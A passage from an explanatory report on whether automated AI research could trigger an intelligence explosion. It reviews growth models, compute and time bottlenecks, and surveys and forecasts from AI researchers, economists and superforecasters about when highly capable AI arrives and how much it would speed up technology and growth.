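The maximum gain is very sensitive to σ. With one task in a hundred unchanged, it is 100 if σ is 0.5 but more than 1,300 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. The maximum gain also depends on what happens to the people whose tasks AI takes over. If they all moved to the remaining task, it would have 100 times as many workers, and the maximum gain with σ at 0.5 would rise from 100 to 10,000. But extra workers don't help if the remaining task is to wait for a drug trial to finish.

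Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no further tasks had been automated after 1950. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did, so most of the gain came from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic". The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

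In their simulations, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth rises gradually and reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do extremely fast. People must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

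Jones and Tonetti calibrate the speed of automation to history, so their results show how much weak links would slow growth if AI spread through tasks roughly as earlier machines did. Neither simulation describes AI that can do everything a researcher does from the start.

### Shrinking the human share

The limit of 1/s is constant only if s, the share of research tasks that people must do, is constant. If that share is 10%, the maximum gain is a factor of 10. If it halved every year, it would be about 0.01% after ten years, and the maximum gain would be a factor of about 10,000. People would always have some tasks left, but those tasks would limit total output less and less.

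Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek argue in a 2026 paper on feedback loops in innovation that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, according to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026). Their analysis includes research on hardware as well as software.

Tadepalli works out what "fast enough" means for software alone. AI has to improve in two ways at once:

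- **Capability.** AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks. Without this, the tasks left to people eventually hold everything back, however cheap the automated tasks become.
- **Efficiency.** AI has to do more work with the same computing. Without this, automating more tasks only spreads the same computers more thinly.

Each condition has its own r, and both have to be greater than 1. Tadepalli estimates r for efficiency at 1.07, the figure in the table, which is barely above 1. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

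The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. However, models' abilities are uneven, and a model may complete a long programming task but fail at a short task that requires good judgement about which experiment to run. If AI remains unable to do a few such tasks, the human share of the work could stop shrinking even while the horizon keeps doubling.

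Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, which used different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. In another 37%, only the capability condition held, so the efficiency condition failed more often. Better data on how fast AI efficiency is improving would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

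Chan and colleagues conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, and that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

### Computing and data

AI research requires computers both to run automated researchers and to test their ideas. If experiments are essential, a larger automated workforce might spend most of its time waiting for computers. But better researchers might learn more from each experiment, so more thinking could partly replace the computing used for experiments.

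*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether AI companies can substitute computing for staff, using the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between the two from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If the companies responded by shifting strongly towards computing, the two are probably good substitutes, but if they kept the balance much the same, they probably need both.

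The results depended on how Whitfill and Wu measured computing. When they used the raw amount, σ was about 2.6, which means that researchers and computing can easily replace each other. But the largest AI models kept growing, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

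If σ is below 1, an explosion from software alone is very unlikely. It would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, in which case even a fixed number of human researchers would make faster and faster progress. More efficient algorithms would not remove the compute bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

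Neither estimate is reliable. The study has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing went to research. They applied OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024, when it spent a third as much on research computing as on training, to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they admit that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong.

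Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so. But small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow.

They think a shortage of data would matter more in some fields than in others. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research is partly like this, since an agent can change code and measure whether the new version trains faster. Biology depends more on slow, expensive or noisy experiments.

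### The time each round takes

If r is greater than 1, the growth equation predicts that technology will become infinite on a definite date. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, for example, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into about five and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this, but he thinks the prediction shows a fault in the equation, which assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next.

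In practice, someone has to build the improved system before it can do research. Ord calls the length of one round of this feedback the generation time. Designing a new method of making chips can take decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but doing that repeatedly without changing the model would probably soon stop helping.

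Ord proves that growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the rounds take 1 month, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two months. If they take 1 month, then 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Growth therefore cannot become infinite by a fixed date if the generation time has a minimum, even one second, however large the improvement in each round.

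Growth could still be very fast. If every round took three months and made AI four times as efficient, efficiency would rise 256-fold in a year. Ord thinks it plausible that automation will shorten the rounds until they reach a minimum length, so that growth accelerates for a while, then continues at a high but steady percentage rate, and eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit. He points out that even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of AI progress every year.

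Ord's argument also makes an explosion harder to recognise. AI efficiency might rise by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If growth kept accelerating like this, it would always head towards infinity on a fixed date under the standard equation, but it might not in Ord's more general model. In his model, the outcome depends on how far the rounds can shorten, which researchers could not work out from a few months of data.

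Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit AI research. The most important of these processes is probably the initial training of a new model, which can take three months or more. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much time either approach could save.

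### How strong the feedback is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their test is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the stock of computing stopped growing.

One analysis, which measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that the feedback between AI ability and AI research would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. These gains compound, so a model that scored ten points higher would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, or about 4 times at 15%.

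Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet. But the figure has been rising, and they think it could pass the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues agree, but they rely on this study, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is very rough. Engineers may misjudge how much faster they work. A point on the index may also represent different amounts of ability at different levels, so a figure from past models may not apply to the next ones. AI companies could provide better evidence by publishing how much they spend on staff, experiments and automated research, and how quickly their algorithms are improving.

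AI could still have a substantial effect on research even if the figure is below 15%. The stock of computing is growing quickly, so AI progress could accelerate even if the feedback could not sustain an acceleration by itself.

### Efficiency, intelligence and other technology

These economic models mostly describe efficiency rather than intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026. That gain alone would make GPT-2 much faster to train without making it more intelligent. Developers can use the time saved to train a better model, but the equation doesn't measure how much better it would be.

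Ord therefore calls the process in the standard model an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He considers it a lower bound, since AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful. But he says nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

The standard equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can match one very good one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. If great researchers have ideas that no crowd of weaker ones would have, making a mediocre AI system cheaper will advance research less than the equation predicts, and making it more capable will advance research more.

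Even if AI ability grew explosively, other technologies might advance more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that improve AI research from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI system could become extremely good at speeding up neural network training, where results are easy to measure, without becoming much better at designing batteries. Ord similarly doubts that today's methods, even with unlimited computing, would succeed at tasks where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one.

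Chan and colleagues are less certain about the effect on other technologies than about AI research itself. They think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades. But they also say that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and meeting regulations all take time. An r greater than 1 therefore supports the first of the two steps that Epoch AI distinguishes, in which automated research produces far better AI, but not the second, in which that AI quickly builds advanced technology.

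Competition could also change the kind of research companies do. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, firms invent by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields is riskier but produces more radical inventions. AI makes distant combinations easier, so firms at first become more ambitious. But AI also helps their rivals, and each new invention earns profits only until a rival replaces it. Once AI does enough of the research, firms may switch to small, safe improvements because they no longer expect to profit from a radical invention for long. Inventions would then come more often, and overall knowledge might still grow faster, but each invention would add less. This theoretical result holds only under certain conditions, and the model assumes that firms do research for profit, which many universities and governments do not.

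Economic growth is an imperfect measure of invention. GDP adds up the market value of what a country produces, so it can miss much of the benefit of a cheap invention. In 1836 the banker Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest people in the world, died of an infection that a few dollars' worth of antibiotics would probably cure today. A course of antibiotics directly adds only its price to GDP, even if it saves the patient's life.

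Weak links widen the gap between GDP growth and invention. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so if σ is 0.5, an infinite supply of software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti's forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 is therefore compatible with enormous progress in some technologies. Conversely, GDP could grow very quickly with few new inventions. Binder's fully automated economy doubles roughly every year without further breakthroughs, because robots build more robots and factories to existing designs.

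## Surveys and forecasts by economists and AI researchers

Growth models depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much slow tasks hold back the rest of research. A more direct approach is to survey informed people about what they expect. The longest-running survey on this subject is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has sent it four times to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals.

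AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

### Dates for machines that can do everything

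The survey's main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents instead estimate when people could build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each milestone.

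| Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey round it is 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Until someone explains it, neither date is a reliable guide to what AI researchers believe.

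The form of the question also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance of an event reaches 50%, and others for the chance that it happens by a given year. People tend to give later forecasts when asked for the chance.

Researchers also disagree widely with each other. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives only a few combinations of year and probability, so analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then choose how to combine the curves. In Adamczewski's analysis, which gives equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations, the median researcher saw a 20% chance of full automation by 2048. A quarter of researchers put the chance below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

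### Whether technology would then accelerate

AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They were then asked how likely it was that global technological progress would become dramatically faster as a result, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of that point and within thirty.

In 2016, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a tenfold acceleration within two years, and the middle half of answers ranged from 5% to 50%. In 2022, the median estimate for thirty years was 80%. These estimates fit the middle version of the discovery claim, but even a tenfold acceleration falls far short of the strong version.

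Respondents gave a more dramatic answer when AI Impacts worded the question differently. It presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent in 2022 gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and AI might do most research before it can do every task. But the second question included an argument only for rapid acceleration, which may have made it seem more plausible.

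AI researchers had similar expectations before modern language models existed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after high-level machine intelligence.

Where researchers work may affect their answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. With only 25 interviews, the study can show the arguments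 on each side but not how common each view is among researchers.

### Economists' forecasts under rapid AI progress

Economists expect much smaller effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy, and the superforecasters had performed exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

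Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of research in months or days. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, compared with 47% for a "moderate" scenario and 39% for a "slow" one.

Participants then forecast the annual growth of the American economy, first overall and then on the assumption that each scenario came true. These are the median forecasts for 2045–2049:

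| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The median economist expects that even with AI able to compress years of research into days, the American economy would grow more slowly than it did during the post-war boom of 1951 to 1973, when it grew by about 4.1% a year. It has recently grown by about 2.4% a year. In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow adoption, citing electrification and the personal computer. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

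GDP can grow without new inventions, as in Binder's automated economy, so the forecasts for total factor productivity are more relevant to discovery. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of GDP growth that extra workers, machines and buildings do not explain, and economists often use it as a rough measure of technological progress. It has recently been about 1% a year. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist and the median AI expert both expected 2.5% a year in 2045–2049.

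Economists and AI experts differ on GDP growth but agree on productivity growth. One possible reason is that AI experts expect more robots and factories rather than faster invention, though the medians for GDP and productivity growth come from partly different sets of people.

A rise from 1% to 2.5% is also far below the tenfold acceleration that AI Impacts' respondents thought likely within thirty years. However, AI Impacts asked about AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, which is more advanced than the AI in the rapid scenario. It also asked about technology worldwide, whereas American productivity figures can leave out almost all the benefits of a new medicine. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is real disagreement.

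Other polls of economists are less detailed. When the Clark Center polled leading economists in 2025, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much, according to Karger and colleagues. Individual economists' calculations vary widely. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Those figures are based on the adoption of systems like GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about the effects of superhuman AI.

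### Disagreement about timing and about effects

Two people can make different economic forecasts because they disagree about how soon capable AI will arrive or about what it will do. Suppose two economists both expect 4% growth with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%. Suppose instead that both give it a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 13%. Their overall forecasts are then 2.2% and 4.2%.

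Karger and colleagues asked experts about both the arrival of highly capable AI and its economic effects. They found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about those effects. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters largely agree on the economics and differ over whether such AI will arrive.

The finding suggests that better forecasts of AI ability would not settle the dispute. Someone certain of rapid AI progress by 2030 still has to decide whether adoption will be slow and whether experiments will hold research back. Disagreement within each group was also larger than the differences between groups, so a headline such as "economists doubt that AI will transform growth" hides a lot of variation. Karger and colleagues combined every economist's full range of forecasts and found about a one in ten chance that growth would exceed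 8.4% a year in 2045–2049 if AI progress was rapid.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the economists' survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes them as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy experts. Superforecasters answer the same questions. Neither LEAP nor the economists' survey has a separate group of historians, though many arguments for slow adoption come from economic history.

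In its round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

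LEAP's median date of 2050 is later than AI Impacts' date of 2042, although LEAP's definition leaves out most physical work and so should be easier to meet. The true gap is larger, because LEAP's dates are conditional on the technology arriving this century. Combining the 80% chance that it does with the median date gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy experts as well as AI researchers, and its dates are for when panellists will agree that the technology exists, whereas AI Impacts' date is for when it will be feasible.

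### How earlier forecasts have fared

None of the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence has passed, so only shorter forecasts can be checked. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to translate languages as well as amateur human translators by 2024 and to write high-school essays by 2026. The translation forecast was roughly right, but language models could write passable school essays by 2023.

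Recent forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved that score in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

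*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. In 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians confirm it, AI will have solved the problem about 14 years before the forecast's deadline.

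Forecasters who underestimate AI's test scores do not necessarily underestimate how much new technology it will produce. They could be too pessimistic about mathematics competitions and still be right about clinical trials. Experts have also been too optimistic about AI's practical effects, as Hinton was about radiology.

The same review describes a different fault in older predictions, called moving-horizon bias, in which people place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the prediction. AI Impacts' results do not follow this pattern so far, because the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. But the expected date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that respondents had not held firm views before.

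### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Only 3% of the economists and AI experts that Karger and colleagues contacted completed their survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region changed them little. Karger and colleagues could not adjust for interest in AI, which might make someone more willing to spend a day on the questions.

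AI Impacts' respondents may also differ from the researchers who did not take part. Some declined because of the survey's content. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to questions written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. This assumption is hard to avoid when asking how such machines would affect technology, but researchers who find it absurd are probably less likely to respond.

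Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This suggests that the mix of groups wasn't badly skewed, but it can't show whether researchers' opinions affected who replied within each group. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

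People may interpret a term differently even when a survey defines it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that it already existed, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. In addition, 26% said that AI that improves itself with little human help existed, and 35% said that it was between 3 and 25 years away.

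Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that 250 respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and said whether AI would bring it sooner. Someone who expected to save a month could give the same answer as someone who expected to save nine years, so the result shows very little about how much faster they expect discovery to be. The respondents also came from OpenAI's own programme for academic researchers, so they had already chosen to use AI.

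Percentages are also easy to misread. Experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the LEAP panel's rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. An earlier version of *Introducing LEAP* stated that they had given the scenario a 23% chance, which was later corrected. An expert could make the same prediction while being certain that another scenario would be the most popular choice.

### What an average adds to the arguments

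Averaging many forecasts can cancel out individual errors. If 100 people each make an independent error of about 20 years, the error in their average will be about two years. But experts who read the same papers and rely on the same historical examples do not make independent errors. If economists are wrong to compare AI with electrification, surveying more of them won't correct the mistake.

Forecasters also have no record of predicting events like the arrival of superintelligence. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or so and resembled past events. Their low estimate of AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad shows this skill may not carry over to rapidly changing technology.

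Surveys are still useful for checking whether a forecast is typical of expert opinion. According to Portfolio, LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, so forecasts like Amodei's for biology are not typical. But a typical opinion can be wrong, and the reasons behind a forecast matter more than how many people share it.

More specific survey questions could make those reasons easier to test. A survey could ask battery engineers or doctors who run clinical trials how many rounds of experiments a particular invention would need and how long the shortest round could be, rather than whether technological progress in general would become ten times faster. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, but they have direct experience of such delays.
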